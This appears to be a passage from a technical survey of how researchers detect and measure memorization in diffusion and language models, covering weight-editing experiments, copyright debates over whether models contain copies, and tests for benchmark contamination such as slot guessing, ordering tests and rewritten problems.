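The baseline is either the same model without the prompt or a less-trained version with the prompt. The baseline and the model being tested both work on the same nearly finished picture. In a plain black area, the baseline also predicts black pixels with little variance, so if both curvatures are 100, the difference is zero. In a memorized area, the baseline might allow a variance of 0.5, which gives a curvature of 2 and a difference of 98.

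Kim and Lee tested this on two versions of Stable Diffusion. For partial copies, they compared the area the method marked with the area known to be copied, dividing the overlap by the total area covered by either. To detect memorized prompts, they also averaged the curvature over each picture and used a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of non-memorized prompts.

| Measure | Overlap with copied area, v1.4 | Memorized prompts detected, v1.4 | Memorized prompts detected, v2.1 |
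|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature alone | 0.586 | 8.2% | 0% |
| Minus the model without the prompt | 0.899 | 98.2% | 95.0% |
| Minus a less-trained model | 0.921 | 90.0% | 96.3% |

Marking the whole picture as copied would give an overlap of 0.560, so curvature alone was almost useless. Subtracting a baseline helped greatly on the same pictures and prompts.

The detection rates may be lower in practice, because the comparison prompts were not matched to the memorized ones. About 85% of the memorized prompts for the second version of Stable Diffusion begin with "Shaw Floors", while the comparison prompts came from general collections, so part of the task may have been to tell flooring advertisements from ordinary captions. The method also isn't designed to detect memorization of a celebrity's face or an artist's style, which can appear in many different arrangements of pixels.

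### Applying the tests to text

Some of these tests have versions for text. Favero and colleagues trained a diffusion model on 64 to 1,024 short Wikipedia passages. The model fills in hidden characters instead of removing noise. Memorization again began at a time proportional to the dataset's size. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) extends the prefix-and-suffix test to such models by allowing the hidden tokens to be anywhere in the passage.

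The interval before memorization offers less protection in ordinary language models. *The Secret Sharer* showed that stopping training early does not always prevent them from memorizing a particular passage.

A split-data test is possible for any language model that a researcher can train twice. Comparing the probabilities that the two models give to the same text would work better than comparing generated text, because two similar models can write different continuations once a single token differs. The same pair of models would also give a rough estimate of counterfactual memorization. Near-duplicates are the main difficulty, because two halves of a web dataset would share far more wording than two sets of filtered photographs share pixels.

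Pixel curvature has no direct equivalent for text, because a token can't change by a small amount, and curvature in a language model's weights is a different quantity. But subtracting a baseline works for both images and text. Morris and colleagues use a reference model as the baseline. Neither their method nor Kim and Lee's can detect memorization of an item that the baseline has memorized equally well.

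## What the measurements show about a model's weights

A model that can recite a page of a novel, but can't do the same with comparable unseen text, must hold information about that page in its weights. People often go further and say that a memorized text has a place in the network, or that a model keeps its memories apart from its skills. These are three different claims, and each needs its own evidence:

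- **Encoding:** the weights hold information about the text.
- **Location:** that information sits in parts of the network that a researcher can identify.
- **Separation:** those parts are distinct from the ones the model uses for general skills.

Extraction checked against matched controls, comparisons of models trained with and without an item, and counts of memorized bits all measure what a model predicts, not how it arrives at the prediction. They therefore support only the claim that the weights encode an item. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, point out that anyone can find the exact 1s and 0s that make up a text file on a computer, but even the people who build a language model generally can't say where its weights hold a given text.

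Researchers have to change part of a network to test where it stores a memorized text. If they alter a few weights and the model can no longer reproduce one text but can still reproduce others it had memorized equally well, this is evidence that those weights matter for that text in particular. Evidence that memorization is separate from generalization also requires the model's general skills to survive the change.

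### Ordering weights by curvature

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for a division that holds across many memorized texts. They used the curvature of the loss, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move in a given direction.

They split each weight matrix into simple components. A component responds to one pattern in the signals entering the layer and adds one pattern to the signals leaving it. Its average curvature is approximately

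curvature ≈ μ × λ

where μ is how strongly the input pattern occurs in typical text, and λ is how sensitive the loss is to the output pattern. Merullo and colleagues estimated both from about 20 million tokens.

Memorized text relied more on the components with low curvature, although earlier studies had linked memorized items to high curvature. In one layer of OLMo 2 7B, the half of the components with the lowest curvature responded 23.1% more strongly to memorized text than to other text, while the tenth with the highest curvature responded 26% more strongly to the other text.

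The two findings are compatible because the earlier studies measured curvature for one item at a time. Suppose a memorized passage depends on a direction that matters for no other text. The curvature in that direction might be 100 for the passage and zero for 999 others, for an average of 0.1. A direction that helps with grammar might have a curvature of 1 for all 1,000 passages, and so an average of 1. The memorization direction is then 100 times sharper than the grammar direction for the memorized passage, but ten times flatter on average.

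Merullo and colleagues then removed low-curvature components from three of the model's 32 layers. They tested the edited model on training passages with 48-token suffixes and on historical quotations, for which the model had to supply the last eight tokens. They compared their edit with BalancedSubnet, which uses examples of memorized text to learn which weights to switch off, and with singular value decomposition (SVD), which ranks a matrix's components by size and needs no data.

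| Edit | Passages still recited exactly | Quotations still recited exactly | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| Removing low-curvature components | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| Removing small SVD components | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

BalancedSubnet suppressed mainly the kind of text it had been trained on. The curvature edit also worked on quotations that had not been used to tune it, which suggests that different memorized texts depend on similar components. However, SVD did about as well without measuring curvature. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in the one-billion-parameter version, where 27.7% of the quotations remained memorized, compared with 39.6% after SVD. All of the edits had side effects. The curvature edit raised perplexity by 20%, making the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary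 text.

### Memorized or narrowly used?

The edit affected some abilities much more than others:

| Task | Share of original accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering from a supplied text (open-book) | 93–99% |
| Recalling facts without a text (closed-book) | 74–86% |
| Mathematics with much arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

Arithmetic is in the wrong place for this to be a scale from reasoning to memorization. In one word problem, three cities have 20, 80 and 160 sheep. The edited model worked out all three numbers in the same words as the original model, then added them up to 220 instead of 260. It may have lost a memorized sum, or a precise mechanism for addition that few other texts require. Merullo and colleagues say their results don't settle which.

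The distinction matters because a model that works out a sum is generalizing, even if it uses highly specialized components. One of the arithmetic tests used two-digit numbers, which form only 8,100 ordered pairs, so a large training set could easily contain every addition. Four-digit numbers form 81 million pairs, so adding them would better test whether the edit damages calculation itself.

The results on facts also suggest that the ordering reflects how widely the model uses a component. Accuracy on the names of company chief executives fell by 78%, while accuracy on each country's largest city changed by only a few points. A model has to learn both kinds of fact from its training data, but chief executives' names come up less often. The method averages curvature over a large sample of text, so it probably favors components that the model uses for many texts, and memorized passages would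 then be an extreme case of narrow use.

The evidence for separation is better in image classifiers, because the researchers knew which labels were memorized. They trained a network on ImageNet with random labels on 10% of the images. Before the edit, the network gave the random label for 81.6% of those images and the true label for 10.5%. Afterwards, it gave the random label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%, although it had never been trained on those true labels. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network could evidently still recognize most of the mislabeled images, and the edit removed what had been overriding that ability.

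### Memories built on general skills

*Reason to Rote* gives an example of such an override inside a small language model. The researchers trained one model on 40,000 four-digit additions and another on questions that require combining two facts, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" They replaced about 5% of the training answers in each set with wrong ones.

The addition model first learned to add. By step 4,000 it gave the correct first digit for nearly all the corrupted problems, even though its training data contained only wrong answers to them. It began memorizing the wrong answers after about step 5,000, and by the end of training it reproduced them almost perfectly. It still computed the right answer before producing the memorized one. About 50% of the predictions decoded from an intermediate layer matched the correct first digit, and about 10% matched the memorized one.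 At the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%.

The researchers then traced each model's circuits, the sets of components and connections that account for its answers. In the two-fact model, the circuit for answering new questions correctly appeared to lie inside the larger circuit for recalling memorized wrong answers. To answer the question about Adam correctly, a model must first work out that his mentor is Drew. Recalling a memorized wrong answer doesn't logically require this step, but because the circuits overlapped, removing the signal for the intermediate person still made the model substantially worse at recalling such answers.

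This overlap counts against complete separation, but it doesn't rule out selective removal. If the general circuit lies inside the memorization circuit, some components outside the general circuit serve only memorization. In the addition model, even small changes to shared components can be enough for memorization. One neuron normally responded to sums between 7,000 and 9,000. Its activation for 3536 + 4028 fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after the model memorized the wrong answer, 6108. When the researchers restored the earlier activations in the model's later layers, recall of wrong answers dropped sharply and accuracy on new sums returned to 100%.

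These models had four and eight layers, and their memorized items contradicted a rule that they had learned. A passage from a novel doesn't contradict such a rule, and a model that recites it uses its knowledge of English to predict many of the words. Memorized prose may therefore be more deeply mixed with general skills than a wrong sum is.

### How memorized passages form during training

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* examines this mixing in Pythia models. The researchers chose 32 memorized sequences that occur more than five times in the training data, 32 that occur up to five times, and equal numbers of non-memorized sequences for comparison. At successive checkpoints, they simulated a training update and broke down its effect on each sequence's loss:

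change in loss = − sensitivity × size of update × alignment

Sensitivity is how much the loss changes when the weights change. Alignment ranges from 1, when the update moves the weights in the direction that most reduces the loss on the sequence, to −1, when it moves them in the opposite direction.

An update from the sequence itself had an alignment of 0.3 to 0.4 for frequent memorized sequences, about 0.25 for rare memorized ones and about 0.18 for non-memorized ones. Updates from other training text worked against the frequent memorized sequences, so the model partly forgot them between repetitions. This may be why it needed so many repetitions to memorize them. Other text had little effect on either the rare memorized sequences or the non-memorized ones, so a lack of interference can't explain why the model memorized the rare ones and not the others.

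In the one-billion-parameter model, the frequent memorized sequences had a lower loss than the comparison groups by step 256, and the rare ones did by step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. By step 10,000, the model's most likely token was correct at more than 80% of positions in memorized sequences, almost double the share in the comparison groups. The model's score on a test of basic grammar first plateaued at about the same time. The researchers conclude that memorization and generalization develop in parallel.

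That conclusion is doubtful for the rare sequences. If a sequence occurs at most five times at random points in training, the chance that any occurrence falls in the first 1% is less than 5%. A lower loss at step 1,000 must therefore come mostly from the sequences being easier to predict, or from near-duplicates. Separating memorization from general learning in the early curves would require models trained on the same data without these sequences.

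Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) face the same difficulty in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*. They report that benchmark scores improve well after a model has memorized related training text. They count a text as memorized once its loss becomes low and stays low, but they acknowledge that this can happen before the model has trained on the text. In the terms used here, that would be generalization. Another of their findings does bear on separation. It concerns OLMoE, a model that sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, called experts. After the loss on a group of texts had levelled off, the model's choices of experts for different texts kept becoming more alike. The components that process a text can thus change long after the model has learned to predict it.

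### Training a model to keep them apart

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, asked whether a different way of training could separate memorization from general ability. They first showed that the two are hard to separate after ordinary training. They trained a model on 20,000 short children's stories plus 100 others repeated 128 times, then tried to find and switch off the neurons responsible for the repeated stories. This damaged the model's general performance more than removing memorized strings of random tokens did. Experiments that plant random strings may therefore make memorized text look easier to separate than it usually is. They also proved, in a simplified mathematical model, that ordinary training does not reach a separated solution even when one exists.

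Letting repeated stories change only one set of neurons, and all other text change only the rest, did not solve the problem. The general neurons learned less because they could not learn from the repeated stories. They also came to depend on the memorization neurons, so removing those still harmed the model.

Ghosal and colleagues therefore let every text train a shared set of neurons and gave each text some extra ones:

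1. Make 70% of the neurons in the relevant layers shared, and put the other 30% in a pool.
2. Give every training sequence an identifier, which selects a fixed subset of the pool.
3. Whenever the sequence comes up in training, switch on the shared neurons and that subset.
4. After training, delete the pool.

Most other texts leave a given pool neuron switched off, so training on them rarely overwrites what it stores. In the shared neurons, training on other texts gradually erodes details about any one sequence while reinforcing general patterns. Details about individual sequences should therefore build up in the pool.

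A normally trained model had a loss close to zero on the repeated stories. With the new method, deleting the pool raised the loss on these stories to about 66% of the loss for a model that had not memorized them, while performance on new stories stayed about the same as with normal training. Models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, trained mostly on web text, gave similar results. Deleting the pool closed at least half the gap between the loss on repeated stories and the loss on new ones.

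How separate memorization is from general skill therefore depends partly on how developers train a model. The separation was also incomplete, because a loss of 66% means the shared neurons still held much information about the repeated stories. The method also depends on recognizing repetitions. It still worked when 10% of them had wrong identifiers but worked much less well at 50%, which could be a serious problem for web data full of altered copies. Ghosal and colleagues have not tested whether a determined attacker could still extract the text.

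### Storage or retrieval?

When a model stops reciting a passage after an edit, the edit may have destroyed the stored information or only something the model needs to retrieve it. In the experiment with Adam's mentor, for example, removing the signal for Drew impairs recall of a memorized wrong answer, but this doesn't show that the signal contains the answer.

In the Pythia study, researchers ranked parameters by how much each had helped the model learn the memorized sequences. Setting about one in 50,000 of them to zero stopped the one-billion-parameter model from reciting any of the sampled sequences, with little effect on its predictions of other text. In models up to that size, disabling a single attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, was also enough to stop the recitation. The researchers take the parameter results as evidence that their method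 had found where the model stores the memorized sequences.

The study's other results suggest retrieval. The influences that produced memorization were spread over many layers, and alignment was highest in the layers that process each position separately. Most of the parameters the researchers set to zero were in attention layers. An early head could be necessary for every memorized sequence, even unrelated ones, because it helps the model recognize the prefix, while the information about what comes next is stored elsewhere.

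Exact matching also makes removal look more complete than it may be, because a single changed token counts as success. When the same researchers reran the models, 10 to 20% of the sequences that an earlier study had listed as memorized failed the test, probably because of tiny numerical differences between computers. After the curvature edit, the model's output was on average about 34 edits away from the 48-token suffix, but in greedy decoding one early error can change many of the tokens that follow. Measuring the probability of each token in the true suffix would better show how much information is left. Ghosal and colleagues measured loss, so their experiment could reveal partial removal.

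Different prompts can recover some of what an edit seems to have removed. When Merullo and colleagues shifted the position of the prompt, the average length of text that their edited model reproduced exactly rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. They don't claim to have fully removed any memory, and they expect that further training could bring some back. Researchers could test this more directly by retraining the edited model on a passage that the edit seems to have removed and counting how many exposures it needs to relearn it. If it relearns the passage much faster than a similar model that never saw it, the edit left information behind.

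### Does a model contain a copy?

These distinctions matter in copyright law. If a model contains a copy of a book, its developer made a copy by training it, and anyone who downloads the model makes another, even if the model never outputs any of the book. A defence such as fair use might still apply. If the model contains no copy, only its outputs can infringe.

Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), in *The Files Are in the Computer*, argue that a model is a copy of whatever it has memorized. They define a piece of training data as memorized if one can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. Memorization happens during training, so a model that later recites the text had already memorized it. They take no position on whether such copies infringe copyright.

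They were responding to a defence that OpenAI and its supporters raised after the *New York Times* sued in December 2023, that any copying occurs when a user manipulates a chatbot with unusual prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen joked that a toothpick also contains the newspaper's lead article, if one measures its length precisely enough and translates the number into English. But the person measuring the toothpick has to supply the whole article, whereas a prompt of a few words that yields hundreds of pages of *Harry Potter* contains almost none of the text. Lemley and Cooper make the same point about Microsoft Word, which can produce *Hamlet* only if someone types it in.

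*We Should Separate Memorization from Copyright* (Haviv, Elkin-Koren and colleagues, 2026) defends a version of the opposing view. On this view, a model encodes information about its training data, but extracting a work doesn't prove that the model holds a copy, because the user starts the process, chooses how specific the prompt is and may supply much of the work's text. Lemley and Cooper reply that prompts affect whether memorized text becomes visible, not whether training put it there. A properly controlled extraction answers the objection as far as encoding is concerned, because the same prompts fail on text the model was not trained on. Whether encoded information amounts to a copy is a legal question that extraction rates cannot settle.

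US law doesn't seem to require that anyone be able to locate a work in a model's weights or separate it from the rest of them. Under the Copyright Act, a copy is a material object in which a work is "fixed", and people may need a machine to perceive the work. The harder requirement is that the embodiment be stable enough for the work to be reproduced from it. A model's weights don't change between attempts, but sampling may produce a passage on one attempt and something else on the next 999.

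Lemley and Cooper expect US courts to take a functional approach and find a copy only where it is straightforward to extract the work. They distinguish three situations:

- Llama 3.1 70B can generate nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from a short prompt, with the same result every time. A court would probably find a copy.
- The same model trained on *Sandman Slim* but does not reproduce it. They see no copy in any meaningful legal sense, at least as far as current extraction methods can tell.
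- Some works emerge only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. If the model contains a copy of these, it is hard to explain why it doesn't also contain every other text it might have produced.

They consider this outcome likely under current law but unsatisfying as policy. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the lawsuits.

US courts have not yet decided the question, but two European courts reached opposite results in November 2025. In *GEMA v OpenAI*, brought by a German music rights society, the Munich Regional Court found that OpenAI's model contained copies of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. That decision is under appeal, according to Lemley and Cooper. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The court noted that the weights do not directly store the pixels of the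 training images, and that a single image has only a limited effect on them.

The two courts had different models and different evidence, so both could be right about the facts. But the London court's observations don't exclude memorization. A model can encode an image without storing its pixels as a file does. The limited effect of a typical image is also weak evidence about an image with a hundred near-duplicates in the training data. Most of the few images that Nasr and colleagues extracted from Stable Diffusion were duplicated that heavily.

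The legal views can give different answers for the same book. Llama 3.1 70B has memorized more than half of *The Da Vinci Code* too weakly for anyone to extract it verbatim within 100,000 attempts per passage. A court that asked what the weights encode could count that text as copied. A functional test would exclude it, and probably some of the extractable text too, since few people would call 100,000 attempts straightforward.

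## Telling whether a benchmark answer was recalled or worked out

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers. Many benchmarks are public, so a model may have trained on the problems, the answers or both, which researchers call contamination.

Being able to recite a problem is different from recalling its answer. A model that has memorized the text of an addition problem may still add the numbers each time, and a model can recall an answer without being able to recite the problem. Answers on the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model can store one in about 10 bits, while the wording of a 100-token problem takes 300 bits at 3 bits per token. If a model has stored only the link between a problem and its answer, an extraction test, which checks whether the model can recite the problem,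 will not detect it.

A model may also be able both to recall an answer and to work it out. *Reveree* (2026) describes tests on reverse-engineering challenges, in which the solver analyzes a program to find a hidden string called a flag. Models could give some flags from picoCTF, a public collection, after reading only the challenge descriptions, which is close to proof of recall. Yet renaming the challenges and rewording their descriptions changed success rates on picoCTF by at most five points. The models may have solved the reworded challenges by analyzing the programs, or they may have recognized the challenges and recalled the flags anyway.

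### Guessing a hidden answer option

Slot guessing tests whether a model has memorized the wrong answers to a multiple-choice question:

1. Hide one of the wrong options.
2. Show the model the question and other options.
3. Ask it to fill in the hidden option.
4. Compare its guess with the original.

A model can work out the correct option, but it usually can't deduce which wrong ones the writer chose.

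In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to guess a hidden answer option. They used only questions whose options were numbers, formulas or phrases of up to five words, and showed only the options that came before the hidden one. All three models guessed correctly much more often on older finance and machine-learning benchmarks than on questions the researchers had just generated from textbooks.

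The models also guessed some of the hidden options in the new questions, which they could not have memorized. Islam and colleagues suspect that some sets of options follow a pattern. If the first three options are "I only", "II only" and "both I and II", for example, the fourth is probably "neither". The new questions are useful controls, but they are not closely matched to the old ones, so part of the gap may come from more predictable options in the older benchmarks. The gap could also be too small, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and checked the new questions and may easily guess their own wrong options.

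A study without such controls can greatly overstate contamination. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects. They hid a wrong option in each question and, in a separate test, one word of the question. They flagged a question if the model's guess shared at least half its tokens with the hidden option or if it matched the hidden word exactly. On average, they flagged 72.5% of the questions, and concluded that the models had memorized most of MMLU.

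That conclusion doesn't follow. Their baseline for the hidden word was the chance of picking it at random from the whole vocabulary, but anyone who knows some biology can complete "Mitochondria produce most of the cell's ___". The models reproduced the hidden option exactly only 14.2% of the time, and that figure needs to be compared with the rate on unseen questions. DeepSeek-R1 matched at least half of the hidden option 76.6% of the time but never got an option or a word exactly right. Reddy and Karmakar infer that it had stored the meaning of the questions without their wording. But it answered only 29.2% of a separate sample of MMLU questions correctly, barely better than guessing, so an error in collecting or scoring its answers is more likely.

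Slot guessing can also miss contamination. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four open models on Arabic translations of MMLU's test questions and then tested them in English. Mistral 7B's accuracy rose from 57.7% without the translations to 69.0% with all of them. Some of this gain may have come from extra practice with multiple-choice questions, because the researchers did not train a comparison model on translations of other questions. They then shuffled each question's options, hid a wrong one and checked whether the model gave its original position, which would happen 25% of the time by chance. Mistral's rate was near zero. Only a small Llama model was well above chance after training on half or all of the translations, so the test mostly failed to detect exposure that was known to have taken place.

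### Testing for the published order

The order of the questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary. A model that has never seen the file should, on average, give the published order no higher probability than a shuffled one. A model that trained on the file may have memorized which question follows which. Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, turned this into a test:

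1. Divide the benchmark into groups of neighboring questions.
2. Measure the log-probability of each group in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within the group many times and average the log-probabilities.
4. Subtract the average from the figure for the published order.
5. Test whether the mean difference over all groups is above zero.

For each group,

difference = log P(published order) − average log P(shuffled orders)

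Shuffling the questions keeps their wording and difficulty the same, so each group acts as its own control. If the published order is arbitrary, the test has a known false-positive rate.

To check the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 20 billion tokens that included ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The test missed all three sets inserted once and detected all seven inserted at least ten times. In further experiments, the limit of detection was around four copies. In 2023 they tested four public models on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The strongest result, for Mistral 7B on a set of science questions, had a p-value of 0.001, which is borderline given about 30 comparisons.

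*MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports that the same test flagged most of a group of seven-billion-parameter models on multilingual benchmarks. Some of these may be false alarms, because the order of a benchmark is not always arbitrary. XQuAD, one of the flagged benchmarks, has several questions about each paragraph. If these are together in the file, the published order is more coherent than a shuffled one, and any good language model will give it a higher probability. Oren and colleagues checked for this problem by testing models that could not have seen the benchmarks. These models also gave the published order a higher probability for 14 of MMLU's files, so Oren and colleagues set those files aside.

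The ordering test can prove that a model trained on a benchmark file, but it doesn't show whether that training raised the model's score. It misses questions that entered the training data one at a time, in a different order or in different words. It also requires token probabilities, which many commercial models don't provide.

### Changing the problems

Researchers can check whether contamination affects a score by changing the problems and retesting the model. Suppose a model gets 90% of a benchmark's original problems right, but only 78% of variants with different numbers. The whole 12-point drop counts as memorization only if the variants are as hard as the originals. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) notes that new numbers also change a problem's mathematical constraints. If people who have never seen either version solve 80% of the originals and 75% of the variants, about 5 of the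 12 points may come from added difficulty, leaving 7 for memorization.

Chance also affects the size of the measured drop. With 100 problems in each version, the 95% confidence interval for the drop is about 2 to 22 points, and with 1,000 it narrows to about 9 to 15.

Even when measured exactly, the drop in a model's score from the original problems to comparable new ones can understate the share of answers it recalled. If a model recalled the answers to 40 of 100 original problems but could have solved 28 of those 40 without recall, then recall added only 12 points to its score. A strong model could recall many answers and show no drop, because it could have solved those problems anyway.

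In *VeRA*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to produce variants automatically. The model turned each problem into a template with blanks, a program that generates values for the blanks, and a program that computes the answer. The answer program had to give the original answer when run on the original values. The researchers tested 16 models from 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on four mathematics benchmarks. These included GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, and Beyond-AIME, whose problems are at least as hard as the hardest on the AIME.

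| Benchmark | Difficulty for these models | Circulation | Change in average accuracy on variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Easy | Very wide | +0.35 points |
| Beyond-AIME | Hard | Limited | Almost none |
| AIME 2024 | Hard | Wide | −14.2 points |
| AIME 2025 | Hard | Wide, but for less time | About half the drop for AIME 2024 |

Rewriting the AIME 2024 problems lowered average accuracy from 84.46% to 70.25%, and every model did worse. Because the same rewriting had no effect on the other two sources, Cheng and colleagues conclude that the models were familiar with the original AIME problems.

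This is good evidence, but the controls have weaknesses. GSM8K is so easy for these models that slightly harder variants might not lower their scores. Rewriting also seems to have removed some faulty GSM8K questions, which could hide a small drop. For Beyond-AIME, 11 of the 100 variants only restate the original problem. Neither control shows that the AIME 2024 variants are no harder than the originals, whose writers may have chosen numbers that give a neat solution. In two published examples, a model applied a feature of the original solution to a variant where it no longer held. The model may have recalled that solution, or the new numbers may have made the problem more complicated. The smaller drop for AIME 2025 supports familiarity as the explanation, since both sets come from the same contest. Giving both versions to people who had never seen them would test whether they are equally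 hard.

A model's specific wrong answer can be better evidence of recall than a lower score. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) describes changing a single number in a problem and checking whether the model still gives the original answer. If it does, and the correct answer has changed, the model probably recalled the original answer, even if the new problem is harder.

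That experiment and the one in *Reveree* tested only problems that the model had solved in their original form. This selection can itself cause a drop in accuracy. If a model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, then on a second attempt it will solve only about half of the problems it solved the first time, even if they are unchanged. Rerunning the unchanged problems would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

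Rewording a problem can make it harder even if the mathematics stays the same. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o rewrite about 100 MMLU questions to describe people and things instead of naming them. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 54.5%. But working out who or what a description refers to is an extra step, so the drop is weak evidence of memorization. The published averages are also inconsistent, with a drop of 7.0 points when averaged by model and 11.5 when averaged by subject.

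### Writing new problems of equal difficulty

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, took more care over difficulty than most. They had people write 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, without help from language models, and called the result GSM1k. They matched the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match in three ways:

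- In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.07 problems from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k.
- When people tried to pick out the one new problem among five, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing.
- Two models trained on data from before GSM8K's publication did about equally well on both sets.

In mid-2024, the models with the largest drops scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K, while the best models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that gave GSM8K's test problems a higher probability tended to have larger drops, with a rank correlation of 0.6, which suggests that some had partly memorized them. These models are now obsolete, but the study is still a good template because it matched the two benchmarks carefully.

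A model whose score dropped could still work out some answers. Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them. Almost all of Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k, but its largest model did not. Zhang and colleagues think Mistral is unlikely to have removed the test problems from only that model's training data. They suspect that a strong enough model can solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

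The ordering test had shown no sign that Mistral 7B trained on GSM8K (p = 0.507). The two results are compatible, because a model can benefit from reworded or very similar problems, or from single problems copied onto web pages, without having trained on the benchmark file in its published order. Failing to find one trace of contamination is therefore only weak evidence that contamination didn't affect a score.

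New problems are useful only until models train on them, which can happen once the problems are public. Zhang and colleagues kept GSM1k private but promised to release it by June 2025.

### How suddenly a code model fails

Researchers can also change a problem in small steps and look at how suddenly performance falls. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, a study presented in April 2026, did this with eight open code models on 19 benchmarks. They reworded written instructions or replaced variable names in code with random ones, at five levels of increasing strength, and calculated

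sensitivity = largest fall in performance from one level to the next

Suppose one model's performance goes from 0.90 to 0.88, 0.35, 0.33, 0.31 and 0.30 as the changes to the prompt get stronger, while another's falls evenly from 0.90 to 0.30. Both lose 0.60 in total, but the sensitivity is 0.53 for the first and 0.12 for the second. The idea is that a model loses a memorized answer suddenly once the prompt no longer resembles the training text, while a general skill degrades gradually.

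StarCoder had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, far above the other models. Its training data included APPS, so the high sensitivity seems to reflect real memorization. But the data also included CodeContest, another benchmark, where StarCoder's sensitivity did not stand out in the same way.

Two benchmarks that many researchers suspected of contamination had low sensitivity. For Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java programs, it was 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 for other program-repair benchmarks. For CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws, it was below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned general patterns in this code, but they also note that a model that has seen many copies of an item may tolerate small changes to it. The mosaic memory experiments support this caution by showing that altered copies in training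 data also contribute to memorization. Low sensitivity could also have a simpler explanation, since a model that calls every program insecure will give the same answers when variable names change and so have a sensitivity of zero.

High sensitivity is also ambiguous, because a model that barely understands a task may fail after any small change. The measure is best used to choose benchmarks for closer study, not to decide whether a model memorized them.

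### Comparing answers with frequencies in the training data

Contamination tests look for particular test items. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, studied whole tasks, asking how closely a model's predictions follow the frequencies of phrases in its training data. They call this distributional memorization and measure it as follows:

1. Collect pairs of phrases with related meanings, one from a test question and one from its answer.
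2. Count the training documents that contain both phrases, and divide by the number of occurrences of the question phrase.
3. Record the probability that the model gives to the answer phrase.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the two sets of figures over all the pairs.

If "capital of France" occurs 1,000 times and "Paris" appears with it in 600 documents, the figure from the data is 600/1,000, or 0.6. The correlation is 1 if the model and the data rank all the pairs in the same order, and about 0 if their rankings are unrelated.

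Wang and colleagues applied this to Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, after checking that the training data had no long overlaps with the test sets.

| Task | Correlation with the training data | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions | Strongest, above 0.35 | Correlation rises |
| MMLU questions that mainly need knowledge | Above 0.25 | Correlation falls |
| MMLU questions that need reasoning | Generally weaker | Correlation falls |
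| Translation | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never occur in the training data |
| GSM8K | Not significant | Rankings differ more from the training data |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models rely more on memorization for factual questions and more on generalization for reasoning and translation. This is plausible, because nobody can work out a trivia answer from general principles. But a high correlation doesn't show that a model memorized particular items, because a fact repeated in thousands of documents is also a pattern shared across the data. The result for mathematics is also weak. The Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of the GSM8K problems, so their performance is little evidence of how a model that can solve them does so.

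A later study, *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), uses a related measure. It compares a model's predictions with the words that followed the longest matching passage in the training data.

### Two faults in SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from public Python projects. A model receives a description and the project's code, changes the code, and succeeds if the result passes hidden tests. OpenAI released this version in 2024 because, according to its *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, the original benchmark's tests were often too specific and many of its descriptions left out necessary details.

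OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. The company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that some tests reject correct solutions and that models have trained on some of the problems and their solutions.

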